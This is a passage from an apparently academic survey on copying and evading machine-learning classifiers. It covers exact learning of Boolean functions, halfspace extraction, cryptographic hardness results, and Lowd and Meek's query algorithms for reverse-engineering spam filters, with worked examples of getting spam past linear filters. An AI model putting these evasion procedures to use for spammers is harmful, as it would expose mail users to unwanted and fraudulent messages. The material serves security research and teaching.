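Bshouty removed the restriction to uniform inputs by giving the learner equivalence queries as well. *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) introduced the method, which learns any Boolean function exactly, in time and with a number of queries that depend on the size of the function's smallest decision tree. It also efficiently learns functions that can be written both as a short OR of ANDs and as a short AND of ORs. An attacker who can sample real traffic can replace the equivalence queries with Angluin's batches of labelled samples and get a copy with high fidelity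 on that traffic, whatever its distribution. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm lacks this guarantee. Exact learning is harder with membership queries alone. *Exact learning of subclasses of CDNF formulas with membership queries* achieves it only for narrower classes, such as formulas without negations in which each variable appears at most k times.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. It resembles a decision tree, since each path to a "yes" leaf is an AND, but one input can satisfy several ANDs at once, so the argument about leaves no longer holds. Trevisan and Etesami point out that for some short DNF formulas the absolute values of the coefficients add up to an exponentially large number. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, by Blum, Furst and colleagues, showed that Kushilevitz and Mansour's search still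 finds a parity that predicts a DNF formula slightly better than chance. Jeffrey Jackson, a coauthor of that paper, then combined many of these weak predictors, fitting each new one mainly to the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. This produced a polynomial-time learner for DNF that uses membership queries and, like Kushilevitz and Mansour's, assumes uniformly distributed inputs.

### Halfspaces with numerical features

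Linear classifiers take numerical features, so results about them apply more directly to deployed models. A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin has a weight vector w of length 1 and labels x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of x's features. From each label, the attacker learns which side of the plane perpendicular to x contains w. The attacker could extend binary search by choosing each query so that its plane halves the remaining set of possible w, but that set soon becomes a many-sided patch of a high-dimensional sphere, which is impractical to halve exactly.

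*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) replaces the patch with the largest ellipsoid consistent with all the answers so far and centred on the sphere. A standard optimisation routine finds it quickly. Any query perpendicular to the centre rules out half of the ellipsoid, whichever label comes back. Cutting in arbitrary directions can leave a long region with almost no volume, so that w remains uncertain along its length. The method therefore chooses the perpendicular query that cuts across the longest axis. That direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix describing the ellipsoid's shape, which is why the method is called spectral.

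Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen halfspaces with 25, 50 and 75 features, starting from one positive and one negative example. With d features, the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after m queries was about e^(−m/2d), so reaching an error of ε takes about 2d ln(1/ε) queries. For 25 features and an error of 0.0001, it takes about 460 queries. Querying random points on the current best guess of the boundary took more than 30 times as many.

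A counting argument shows that the number of queries can't be reduced much further. An attacker who tolerates an error of ε only has to distinguish weight vectors more than 2ε apart. At least (1/2ε)^(d−1) such vectors fit on the sphere, and each must produce a different sequence of answers. For 25 features and ε = 0.0001, this gives a minimum of about 295 queries. The figure of 460, from experiments with noise-free answers, is not a proven worst case, but it is within a factor of two of this minimum. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the method for extraction, extracting most halfspaces cost $0.09 in queries at Amazon's prices, and the attack outperformed the older line searches of Lowd and Meek.

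### Classes that no fast attacker can copy

For richer classes, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that learning is computationally infeasible even when the learner can choose its queries freely. Their learner has an easier task than an extraction attacker because it never has to write down a hypothesis. It can make membership queries and draw random labelled examples from a distribution D, and then it must predict the label of one more input from D. Anyone with a good copy could make that prediction, so if no efficient learner can do so for a class, no efficient attacker can extract that class with high fidelity on every distribution.

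The proof uses a public-key encryption scheme for single bits, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. The concept is the set of strings that decrypt to 1, so a membership query is a request to decrypt a chosen string. The learner can generate random labelled examples itself by picking bits and encrypting them. Guessing the label of a new example means decrypting a message without the key. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had built a scheme that, under a certain assumption, stays secure even when the attacker can have any other string decrypted first. A successful learner would break this scheme, so no such learner exists if the assumption is true.

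The result holds if at least one of three problems has no fast algorithm: inverting RSA encryption, factoring a certain kind of product of two primes, or recognising squares in arithmetic modulo a composite number. It covers every class that can express decryption compactly, including Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of constant depth (an idealised kind of layered neural network), context-free grammars, and unions or intersections of finite automata (machines that read a string symbol by symbol with a fixed amount of memory).

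Slightly enlarging an easily learned class can make it hard to learn. A single automaton is learnable with membership and equivalence queries, but a union of several is not. Formulas in which each variable appears once are also learnable, but formulas that use each variable up to three times are as hard to learn as formulas in general. This is because any formula can be converted into one that uses each variable at most three times, by giving each occurrence of a variable its own name and adding a condition that all copies of a variable are equal. A cycle of implications can express that condition using each copy twice, so each name appears three times in total. The new formula matches the original whenever the copies agree. Queries in which they disagree don't help the learner, because the answer is always no.

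Angluin and Kharitonov used digital signatures to address DNF formulas and their mirror image, ANDs of ORs (CNF), which encryption had not settled. They start with a CNF formula φ on inputs x and build a larger one that accepts a triple (x, y, z) only if φ accepts x, y is a valid signature for x, and z is a correct record of the steps that verify the signature. The random examples come with signatures attached. To query an x it has not seen, the learner must forge a signature, or the answer is automatically no. Membership queries therefore reveal nothing new, and a learner that succeeds on the larger formulas with queries can be turned into one that succeeds on the original formulas without them. So if suitably strong one-way functions exist, either CNF formulas are learnable from random examples alone (at least when the distribution is not too complex), or they are not learnable even with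 membership queries. The same holds for DNF.

Jackson's algorithm does not contradict this, because it assumes uniform inputs, and a uniformly random string almost never carries a valid signature. The argument also uses distributions that the learner may be unable to sample for itself. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with CNF and DNF when the learner can generate its own examples.

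### Why a hard class can contain easy models

The proofs show only that each fast algorithm fails on some concept in the class, under some distribution, so they don't assure an owner that a particular model in one of these classes is hard to copy. The class of Boolean formulas, for example, is hard because it contains decryption functions. It also contains every halfspace over bits and every small decision tree, but being in the class doesn't make the trees any harder to copy.

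Hardness in this sense cannot apply to a single model, because for any fixed function f, some program prints f without making any queries. An attacker may not know which program that is, but can use extract-and-test to try simple classes. The theorems also describe how the work of extraction grows as models get larger, so they don't give the amount of work needed to extract a formula with 50 variables.

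The cryptographic proofs give more than one bad case per algorithm, because a randomly generated key yields a hard concept with overwhelming probability. An owner could therefore make a model hard to copy by building a cryptographic function into it. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a function. Training fits rules to data in which similar inputs usually have similar labels, whereas good encryption makes the outputs for similar inputs look unrelated.

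Some hard cases become easy when the conditions change slightly. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009) studies inputs whose bits are independent, where each bit's probability of being +1 is shifted slightly at random. For most such distributions, a learner can find the large Fourier coefficients of a decision tree or DNF formula from random examples. Earlier methods used membership queries for this task. A particular trained model could still be hard to extract, but showing that would require evidence from attacks on similar models.

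### When the attacker cannot check the distribution

The algorithms for trees and DNF assume uniform inputs, so the copies they produce may be bad on real traffic without any warning. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning as a remedy. A testable learner draws samples from an unknown distribution and may end without outputting a hypothesis. Any hypothesis it outputs must be nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the distribution, and it must output one if the distribution has the assumed property.

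Lange and Qiao (2026) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science) that this safeguard removes most of the benefit of queries. If a testable learner with membership queries takes time t, then some ordinary learner for the same distribution, using only random examples, takes time polynomial in t. The loss can be large, as with functions that depend on only k of n bits. With queries and uniform inputs, a learner needs time of about 2^k, up to constants in the exponent and factors polynomial in n. With random examples, the best known methods need about n^k, and many theorists believe that no method does much better. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k is roughly a thousand and n^k is 10^30.

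The proof turns the testable learner into an algorithm for telling whether the labels on a sample of uniformly random inputs are pure noise or exactly follow some concept g in the class. The algorithm builds a random function f by flipping a coin for each input when it first comes up, and keeps only the examples whose label agrees with f. It then runs the learner on these examples and answers the learner's membership queries according to f.

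If the labels are noise, the filter keeps every input with the same probability, ½. The inputs therefore stay uniform, so the learner must produce a hypothesis, which will be wrong about half the time on fresh examples because their labels are random. If the labels follow g, then f and g agree on every remaining example, and the learner must either predict the labels well or refuse. Its behaviour therefore distinguishes labels that follow g from noise, even though the answers to its queries were all made up. Earlier work had shown how to turn a procedure that makes this distinction into a learner.

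Lange and Qiao also examined algorithms that use queries only to estimate averages over large sets of inputs, as Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm does. They proved, without relying on unproven assumptions about computation, that such an algorithm cannot be made into an efficient testable learner for decision trees over uniform inputs.

How much this hampers an attacker depends on whether the hidden model belongs to the assumed class. If it does, the class contains a perfect copy, and the attacker can run the algorithm, compare the result with the server on a few thousand real inputs, and discard it if they disagree too often. This check is enough to make the learner testable. If the model lies outside the class, the check is harder to interpret. A copy that disagrees with the server on 20% of real inputs may be the best any small tree could do, or a much better tree may exist that the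 algorithm missed because the traffic is not uniform. Lange and Qiao's theorem implies that when learning from random examples is hard, an attacker with query access has no efficient general way to tell these cases apart.

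## Evasion stated as a learning problem

A spammer needs only one message that gets past the spam filter and still sells the product, not a copy of the filter. An early formal treatment of evasion assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Later work dropped that assumption, which made evasion a learning problem.

### From known filters to unknown ones

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to a message lowers the adversary's utility, and getting the altered message through raises it by a fixed amount. Since the adversary knows every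 weight and the threshold, it can directly calculate which changes would get the message past the filter with the smallest loss of utility. It makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through.

In one test by Dalvi and colleagues, adding a word cost the adversary 1 and the reward was 20. At its strictest setting, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the adversary altered them and all 481 afterwards. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. The researchers also built a filter that anticipates the added words, and it missed only 93, but its owner has to know the adversary's costs and reward. The researchers conceded that neither side is likely to know the other's parameters in practice, and left incomplete information to future work.

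*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of the classifier. They have to learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment, and the paper focuses on experiment. For example, a spammer can open an account that the filter protects, send test messages to it, and see which ones arrive.

Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, shows how much such tests can help a spammer. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on Hotmail messages and estimated how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Without tests, the best approach was to add words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Using a list based on Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy. Using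 a list based on online forum posts, the spammer needed 257 and 149, respectively. A spammer who did not know which filter was in use would therefore not know which list to choose. With test messages, 30 words were enough against either filter.

### The definition of ACRE learning

Lowd and Meek named the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE learning. Each input x has n features, which may be numbers or yes/no values. The hidden classifier c belongs to a known class C, and c(x) is 1 if the classifier flags x and 0 if it does not. The attacker has

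- one flagged input, x⁺, and one unflagged input, x⁻;
- membership queries to c;
- an adversarial cost function a(x), which is never negative and measures how much worse x serves the attacker than the input the attacker would like to use.

A spammer can easily get the two starting inputs, since any blocked spam and any ordinary email will do. Lowd and Meek also assume that the attacker knows the features and can construct any combination of them, which they describe as an idealisation.

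The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any unflagged input:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0.

The inputs that achieve it are the instances of minimal adversarial cost:

IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) = MAC(c, a)}.

The attacker succeeds by finding any member of this set. A class C is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions A if some algorithm succeeds for every c in C and every a in A, using a number of queries polynomial in n, the size of c, and the sizes of x⁺ and x⁻.

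Finding the very cheapest input may take too many queries, so there is also an approximate version. For a constant k, the attacker may return any member of

k-IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) ≤ k · MAC(c, a)}.

If an algorithm can always do this with polynomially many queries, the class is ACRE k-learnable. With k = 2, the input the attacker finds may have up to twice the minimal cost. If the classifier passes the attacker's ideal input, the minimal cost is zero and the factor k allows no slack, but the attacker can detect this case by querying that input once.

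The size of c is the length of its written description, with numbers written as digits. The attacker may therefore make more queries against a filter with a longer description. If the description is a table with a label for each of the 2^n possible inputs, the attacker may query every input and still count as efficient. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues objected that some classifiers have no natural encoded size, and that it is unclear why size should matter to someone looking for one input. They replaced size with the number of steps a binary search needs to find the minimal cost to the desired precision. They also used the attacker's ideal input as x⁺, which simplifies the search but makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer from the queries.

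### Pricing a spam message

Lowd and Meek mostly study linear cost functions:

a(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − x_i^a|, summed over the n features.

Here x^a is the base instance, the email that would make the best sales pitch if there were no filter. The difference |x_i − x_i^a| is how much the spammer has changed feature i, and a_i measures how undesirable each unit of that change is to the spammer. If each feature records whether a word is present, the difference is 1 for every word added or removed and 0 for the rest.

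Suppose the ideal email contains "watches", "discount" and "free". Removing "watches", the name of the product, costs 10, and removing "discount" costs 3. Removing "free" and adding the innocent word "meeting" cost 1 each. The hidden filter gives "watches" and "discount" 2 points each, "free" 1 point and "meeting" −1, and it flags any total above 3.

| Change to the ideal email | Cost | Score | Flagged? |
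|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Remove "free" | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Remove "free" and add "meeting" | 2 | 3 | No |
| Remove "discount" | 3 | 3 | No |
| Remove "watches" | 10 | 3 | No |

The minimal adversarial cost is 2. For k = 2, removing "discount" is good enough because its cost of 3 is below 4, but removing "watches" is not.

Under a uniform linear cost, where every a_i is 1, removing "watches" now has a cost of 1 and is one of the two lowest-cost ways past the filter, although the email no longer names the product. Uniform costs suit a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible.

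These costs are modelling choices, and nobody has measured them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses a linear cost on real spam data to represent the revenue a spammer expects to lose by changing a message, without attempting to make the function perfectly realistic. Its formula omits the absolute values used in Lowd and Meek's and replaces a negative total with zero, so a change in one direction can offset a change in another. In Lowd and Meek's formula, every departure from the ideal email adds to the cost.

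ACRE learning also has no counterpart to the reward in Dalvi and colleagues' game. An algorithm succeeds if it finds the cheapest unflagged message, even if that message costs the spammer 50 and a delivered message is worth only 20.

### How the goal differs from learning the classifier

Lowd and Meek list three ways evasion differs from PAC learning and active learning. One is that the attacker need not learn the whole boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs. After any number of queries, several classifiers may still fit all the answers. Someone who wants a copy must keep querying until the remaining classifiers agree on nearly everything. Nelson and colleagues point out that an evader can stop as soon as a single input belongs to the k-IMAC set of every remaining classifier, however much those classifiers disagree elsewhere.

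Unlike PAC learning, ACRE learning assumes no probability distribution over inputs. Some other learning with queries also needs no distribution, such as the exact learner in Angluin's 1988 paper, which Lowd and Meek cite for active learning.

Finally, the spammer's success depends on the cost of the message found, rather than on the copy's error. A copy with a tiny PAC error can still be wrong about the one email a spammer wants to send. Even a copy that is wrong about half of all email would be useful if it correctly identified one low-cost message that gets through.

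More recent work still separates attackers by what they know and what they want. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers a "gaming" adversary, who knows the classifier and looks for an accepted input near its boundary, and a "learning" adversary, who does not know the classifier and tries to reconstruct it. Lowd and Meek's attacker has a goal similar to the gaming adversary's but, like the learning adversary, does not know the classifier.

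### Few queries can still mean a long computation

ACRE learning limits the number of queries but not the computing time. Lowd and Meek rely on this when they show that any class of Boolean formulas is ACRE learnable if an algorithm can learn it exactly with polynomially many membership queries. Their attacker first learns the formula, then searches all unflagged inputs for the one that minimizes the attacker's cost function. The search may cover an exponential number of inputs, but it needs no further queries.

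For example, suppose a filter looks at 100 words and flags any email that contains both words of some forbidden pair. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and the attacker can test each by sending an email with only those two words, so 4,950 queries reveal the whole filter. Now suppose the attacker's ideal email contains all 100 words, and the attacker wants to remove as few as possible. At least one word from every forbidden pair has to go, so this is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. This class of filters is ACRE learnable, but no known algorithm quickly finds the email with the fewest removals in every case, even for an attacker who can read the filter's code.

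The difficulty here disappears if the attacker settles for k = 2. The attacker goes through the forbidden pairs and removes both words whenever both are still present. The removed pairs have no words in common, and any email that gets through must lack at least one word from each pair, so the attacker removes at most twice as many words as necessary.

Dalvi and colleagues studied an adversary who knows the naive Bayes filter and needs no queries. Even so, if each change to an email can carry an arbitrary penalty, finding the way past the filter with the lowest total penalty is also NP-hard. They rounded the word weights to make the search much faster. When the adversary could add words or substitute synonyms, the calculation took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average.

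### What makes a problem easy or hard

The same classifier can be trivial or nearly impossible to evade, depending on the cost function. If every input has the same cost, the attacker needs no queries, because x⁻ is already unflagged and no input has a lower cost. But if the classifier leaves only two inputs unflagged and the one not supplied as x⁻ has the lower cost, finding it can take exponentially many queries. An attacker who has learned the classifier exactly needs no further queries under any cost function.

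A conjunction, which flags an input only if it meets every condition on a list, is easy to learn exactly. The attacker starts from x⁺ and flips one feature at a time, restoring it before flipping the next. Since x⁺ meets every condition, a flip changes the label only if that feature is on the list. The procedure takes n queries, one for each feature.

Suppose a filter uses five yes/no features: whether the email greets the recipient by name, contains "free", contains "invoice", comes from someone in the recipient's address book, and includes a link. The hidden rule flags emails that contain "free", come from someone outside the address book, and include a link. In Lowd and Meek's notation, this rule is X₂ ∧ ¬X₄ ∧ X₅. The flagged example x⁺ greets the recipient by name and does not contain "invoice".

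| Change to x⁺ | Flagged? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the greeting | Yes | The greeting is irrelevant |
| Remove "free" | No | The rule requires "free" |
| Add "invoice" | Yes | "Invoice" is irrelevant |
| Send from a known address | No | The rule requires an unknown sender |
| Remove the link | No | The rule requires a link |

Each feature could be required, forbidden or ignored, which allows 243 rules. The flagged example x⁺ reduces these to 32 because it shows a value of each feature that the rule accepts. Without a flagged example, n queries are not enough in general, because a conjunction can flag just one input, which is then as hard to find as the hidden 20-bit string earlier. The same method, starting from x⁻, learns a disjunction, which flags an input if it meets any condition on a list.

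A spammer who only wants to evade the filter can often stop sooner. Suppose x⁺ is the ideal email, and changing the greeting or adding "invoice" costs 1, removing "free" costs 2, removing the link costs 10 and getting into the address book costs 20. The spammer tries single changes in order of cost, and the third, removing "free", gets the email past the filter. The two lower-cost features are irrelevant, so no unflagged email can cost less than 2. The spammer still does not know whether the filter checks links or senders, so four rules fit the answers, but the same email is the lowest-cost unflagged email under each of them.

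In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) treat efficient reverse engineering of a classifier as a stronger requirement than ACRE learnability.

| | Concept learning | Model extraction | Evasion (ACRE learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A hypothesis that matches the hidden concept | A copy that matches the hidden model | One unflagged input of lowest cost, or within a factor k of it |
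| Starting information | The concept class | The model class | The classifier class, one flagged and one unflagged input, and the cost function |
| Answers | Labels of chosen inputs; in some versions, counterexamples or random labelled examples | Labels of chosen inputs; on many real services, confidence values too | Labels of chosen inputs |
| Measure of success | No errors, or error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ | Error at most ε, under a chosen error function, with probability at least γ | Cost equal to the minimum, or at most k times the minimum |
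| What counts as efficient | Few queries or examples and, in most versions, polynomial computing time | Few queries, with no limit on computing time | Queries polynomial in n and the sizes of the classifier and starting inputs, with no limit on computing time |

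## Lowd and Meek's algorithms for linear classifiers

An attacker can learn a conjunction quickly because each feature either decides the label or has no effect on it. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked were linear classifiers, with a weight w_i for each feature and a threshold T, which flag x when

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n > T.

If the attacker changes one feature and the label stays the same, that feature may still have a large weight, because the other features can outweigh the change. Lowd and Meek gave two algorithms for this problem, one for numerical features and one for yes/no features.

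### Measuring the weights of numerical features

Doubling every weight and the threshold leaves all labels unchanged, so the attacker can only learn the weights relative to one another. The algorithm for numerical features picks one reference feature, f, and measures the other weights relative to f's weight. It takes a chosen precision ε and has four steps.

1. **Find a sign witness.** A sign witness for f is a pair of inputs, one flagged and one not, that differ only in f. To find one, the attacker starts from the flagged example x⁺ and changes its features one at a time to their values in the unflagged example x⁻. The label must change at some point, because the sequence ends at x⁻. The feature that changes it becomes f, and its weight is positive if the flagged input of the pair has the larger value of f. The attacker sets w_f to 1 or −1 accordingly, which fixes the scale. This step takes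 at most n queries.
2. **Search for the boundary.** A binary search on f, between its two values in the witness, finds an unflagged input whose score is less than ε/4 below the threshold. Lowd and Meek call this distance the gap.
3. **Step away by one unit.** The attacker moves f one unit further from the boundary, so the gap is now between 1 and 1 + ε/4.
4. **Measure the other weights.** From this new input, the attacker moves another feature i until the filter flags the result, first by doubling the distance and then by binary search. If the label changes at distance t, then |w_i|·t equals the gap, so |w_i| is about 1/t.

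The third step is needed because the attacker can calculate the weight from the distance t only if they know the gap. After the binary search, the gap could be 0.01 or a millionth of that. Once the third step adds 1 to the gap, the attacker knows its new size to within a factor of 1 + ε/4.

Suppose a filter with two features flags any input where 2x₁ + 8x₂ exceeds 10. The attacker does not know this rule, but knows that the filter flags (3, 2) and passes (0, 0). The search then runs as follows.

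| Input | 2x₁ + 8x₂ | Flagged? | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 16 | Yes | Changing x₁ from 3 to 0 was not enough |
| (0, 0) | 0 | No (already known) | x₂ is the reference feature, with weight 1 |
| (0, 1) | 8 | No | The boundary on x₂ is between 1 and 2 |
| (0, 1.5) | 12 | Yes | It is between 1 and 1.5 |
| (0, 1.25) | 10 | No | It is between 1.25 and 1.5 |
| (1, 0.25) | 4 | No | After the step back to (0, 0.25), x₁ must rise by more than 1 |
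| (2, 0.25) | 6 | No | It must rise by more than 2 |
| (4, 0.25) | 10 | No | It must rise by more than 4 |
| (8, 0.25) | 18 | Yes | It must rise by between 4 and 8 |

The table leaves out the later queries of each binary search. Four more queries on x₂ narrow the boundary to between 1.25 and about 1.266. The unflagged end of that range, (0, 1.25), happens to lie exactly on the boundary, so the unit step leads to (0, 0.25), where the gap is exactly 1. From there, a binary search between 4 and 8 shows that the label changes just above 4, which gives x₁ a weight of 1/4. The attacker has weights of 0.25 and 1 and a threshold of 1.25, which are the filter's weights and threshold divided by 8.

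The search would never end for a feature with zero weight, because moving that feature never changes the label. The algorithm therefore first moves each feature by 1/δ in both directions, where δ is the smallest relative weight worth measuring. If neither move changes the label, the algorithm records the weight as zero. Lowd and Meek show that setting both ε and δ to 2^(−2·size(c)), where size(c) is the length of the filter's description, yields the exact weights with a polynomial number of queries.

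### From the weights to a low-cost input

Once the attacker knows the weights, it is easy to find a low-cost change that gets past the filter. Under a linear cost function, changing feature i by one unit costs a_i and can lower the score by |w_i|, which is a reduction of |w_i|/a_i per unit of cost. The attacker should change only the feature with the highest ratio, since no other feature lowers the score more for the same cost.

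In the example, suppose the attacker would most like to use the input (3, 2). Its normalised score is 0.25 × 3 + 2 = 2.75, which is 1.5 above the threshold.

| Cost per unit of x₁, x₂ | Ratio for x₁ | Ratio for x₂ | Cost of changing only x₁ | Cost of changing only x₂ | Cheapest unflagged input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | (3, 0.5) |
| 1, 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 6 | 12 | (−3, 2) |

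With equal costs, the attacker lowers x₂ by 1.5. With costs of 1 for x₁ and 8 for x₂, the attacker instead lowers x₁ by 6, although x₁ has only a quarter of x₂'s weight.

The attacker can also use the costs to decide how small a weight to ignore. Lowd and Meek set δ to the smallest ratio between two features' costs, because a feature with a smaller relative weight cannot have the best weight-to-cost ratio. When both costs are 1, δ is 1, so the attacker tries only x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 from (0, 0.25). Neither changes the label, so the algorithm sets the weight of x₁ to zero. The true weight is 0.25, but the error does no harm because x₂ has the better weight-to-cost ratio.

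Since the measured weights are slightly off, the attacker may choose a feature that is not quite the best. Lowd and Meek measure the weights precisely enough that this raises the cost by a factor of at most 1 + ε/4. A final line search, from the ideal input along the chosen feature, overshoots the boundary and raises the cost by at most another factor of 1 + ε/4. The combined factor is at most (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε whenever ε is below 8. This proves that linear classifiers with numerical features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions. For example, if the minimum cost is 1.5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker's cost is at most 1.65.

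The proof assumes that the attacker can give a feature any value. In the second row of the table, x₁ is −3, which is impossible if x₁ counts how often a word appears. If neither feature can go below zero, the attacker can lower x₁ only to 0, at a cost of 3, and must then lower x₂ by 0.75, at a cost of 6. The lowest-cost evasion now costs 9 and changes both features. A feature that must not change is easier to handle because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the attacker can leave it out of the search.

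The attack runs about one line search per feature. Nelson and colleagues give its total number of queries as on the order of n times the number of steps in one binary search. The earlier counting bound for learning halfspaces has the same form and grows with n log(1/ε). In that bound, ε was the error in the weights, whereas here it is the excess cost.

*Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns halfspaces with only about log(n/ε) queries. Each is a quantum query that evaluates the classifier on many inputs in superposition, which an ordinary mail server cannot answer. The algorithm uses a boundary search similar to Lowd and Meek's, but instead of searching in n directions from one input, it searches in one direction from many inputs and measures how the distance to the boundary changes. In the example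 above, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the boundary from x₂ = 1.25 to x₂ = 1, and the size of this shift, 0.25, is the relative weight of x₁.

### Deciding whether a word matters

Most spam filters of the time recorded only whether a word was present. An attacker cannot run a binary search on such a feature, because it has no values between present and absent. Adding a word shifts the score by a fixed amount, so the label changes only if the other words already put the score close enough to the threshold.

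A sign witness for a word is now a pair of emails that differ only in that word, one flagged and one not. If no such pair exists, the attacker can ignore the word, since adding or removing it never changes any email's label. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word has a sign witness is NP-complete. Two queries are enough to check a proposed witness, but, as with the vertex cover problem, there is no known fast method that always determines whether one exists.

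The proof starts from subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly a target t. Lowd and Meek turn the numbers into the weights of a filter's words, set the threshold to t, and add one extra word whose weight is between 0 and 1. Without the extra word, every email has a whole-number score, so adding it can push a score past t only if that score was exactly t. The extra word therefore has a sign witness exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to t.

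For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the extra word has a weight of 0.5. If t is 11, the email with only the words weighted 3 and 8 scores 11 and passes. Adding the extra word raises its score to 11.5, so the filter flags it. If t is 12, the closest scores without the extra word are 11 and 13. Adding 0.5 changes neither label, so the extra word is irrelevant.

This theorem is about computing time. The numbers in a subset-sum problem are all given, so the difficulty remains even for an attacker who can read every weight in the filter and needs no queries. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many queries an attacker needs when the weights are hidden.

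Other arguments give bounds on the number of queries, which depend heavily on which weights are possible. According to Krivcenko and colleagues, if the filter takes a majority vote among k unknown words out of n, on the order of k log(n/k) queries are enough to identify the words. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) studies weights that are whole numbers from 0 to t. Exact learning then takes at least about n^t queries, and the paper's algorithm uses n^O(t), which is polynomial for any fixed t. The paper also cites a proof that if weights can be −1, 0 or 1, a learner needs nearly 2^n queries, about as many as trying every input. Spam filters give negative weights to words typical of legitimate mail.

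The last bound does not apply directly to evasion. It is so high partly because such a filter may flag only one email, but an ACRE attacker starts with a flagged email.

A different example shows that the two starting emails do not always help. Suppose a filter scores emails on 20 words, ten with weight 99 and ten with weight 101, and flags any email that scores above 990. An email with nine or fewer of the words passes, since it scores at most 909, and one with 11 or more is flagged, since it scores at least 1,091. Of the emails with exactly ten of the words, only the one containing all ten lighter words passes, with a score of 990. The others score at least 992.

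If we add a 21st word with weight 1, its only sign witness is the pair of emails made up of the ten lighter words, with and without the new word. Someone who knows the weights can find this pair immediately. An attacker who sees only labels has to find one email among the 184,756 that contain exactly ten of the original 20 words, and each query tests only one of them. Knowing that an email with all the words is flagged and an empty one passes does not narrow the search. The problem therefore requires very little computation but many queries, the reverse of the subset-sum case.

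The same filter shows why an attacker with yes/no features must accept an approximate answer. If the ideal email contains all 20 words, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to remove the ten heavier words, and finding this can take just as many queries. With 100 words and weights chosen the same way, there are about 10^29 candidates. Linear classifiers with yes/no features are therefore not ACRE learnable under uniform costs if the attacker insists on the exact minimum. But removing any 11 of the 20 words gets the email through without any search and costs only 10% more than the minimum.

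### A search that needs no weights

Lowd and Meek's second algorithm guarantees a cost of at most twice the minimum when every change costs the same. It starts from the unflagged example x⁻ and lists all the ways in which it differs from the ideal email. It then tries to shorten the list in two ways:

- undo one change;
- undo two changes and make one new change instead.

After each attempt, the attacker queries the result and keeps it if it still passes the filter. Each successful attempt lowers the cost by 1, and the search stops when no attempt succeeds.

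Suppose an ideal spam email scores 12 points above the threshold, and the spammer can only add words. "Thesis" and "syllabus" each lower the score by 6, "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" by 4, "lunch" and "Monday" by 2, and "regards" by 1. The spammer knows none of these numbers, but has an email that gets through with five added words.

| Step | Added words | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | meeting, agenda, lunch, Monday, regards | 13 |
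| Undo "regards" | meeting, agenda, lunch, Monday | 12 |
| Replace "lunch" and "Monday" with "minutes" | meeting, agenda, minutes | 12 |

The search stops here because dropping any of the three words leaves a reduction of only 8 points, and replacing two of them with "thesis" or "syllabus" leaves a reduction of only 10. The spammer therefore makes three changes, when adding just "thesis" and "syllabus" would have been enough. The ratio of changes made to changes needed can come closer to 2. If ten words that remove 19 points each would be enough, the search can still get stuck on 19 words that remove 10 points each, because replacing two of those words with a stronger one loses a point.

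The proof shows that the search cannot stop at an email with more than twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose the email can get through the filter with as few as m changes, which together remove at least the u points needed. The most helpful of these changes then removes at least u/m points. Now suppose the search has stopped at an email with more than 2m changes. None of them raises the score, because the search would have undone any that did. The filter would also flag the email if any single change were undone, so the remaining changes would together remove fewer than u points.

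Take any 2m of the changes and put them into m pairs. At least one change is left over, so the pairs together remove fewer than u points, and some pair removes fewer than u/m. Replacing that pair with the most helpful change from the cheapest email therefore removes at least as many points as before, and the email still gets through. The search would have tried this replacement, so it could not have stopped. (If the two emails have some changes in common, the argument applies to the changes they do not share.)

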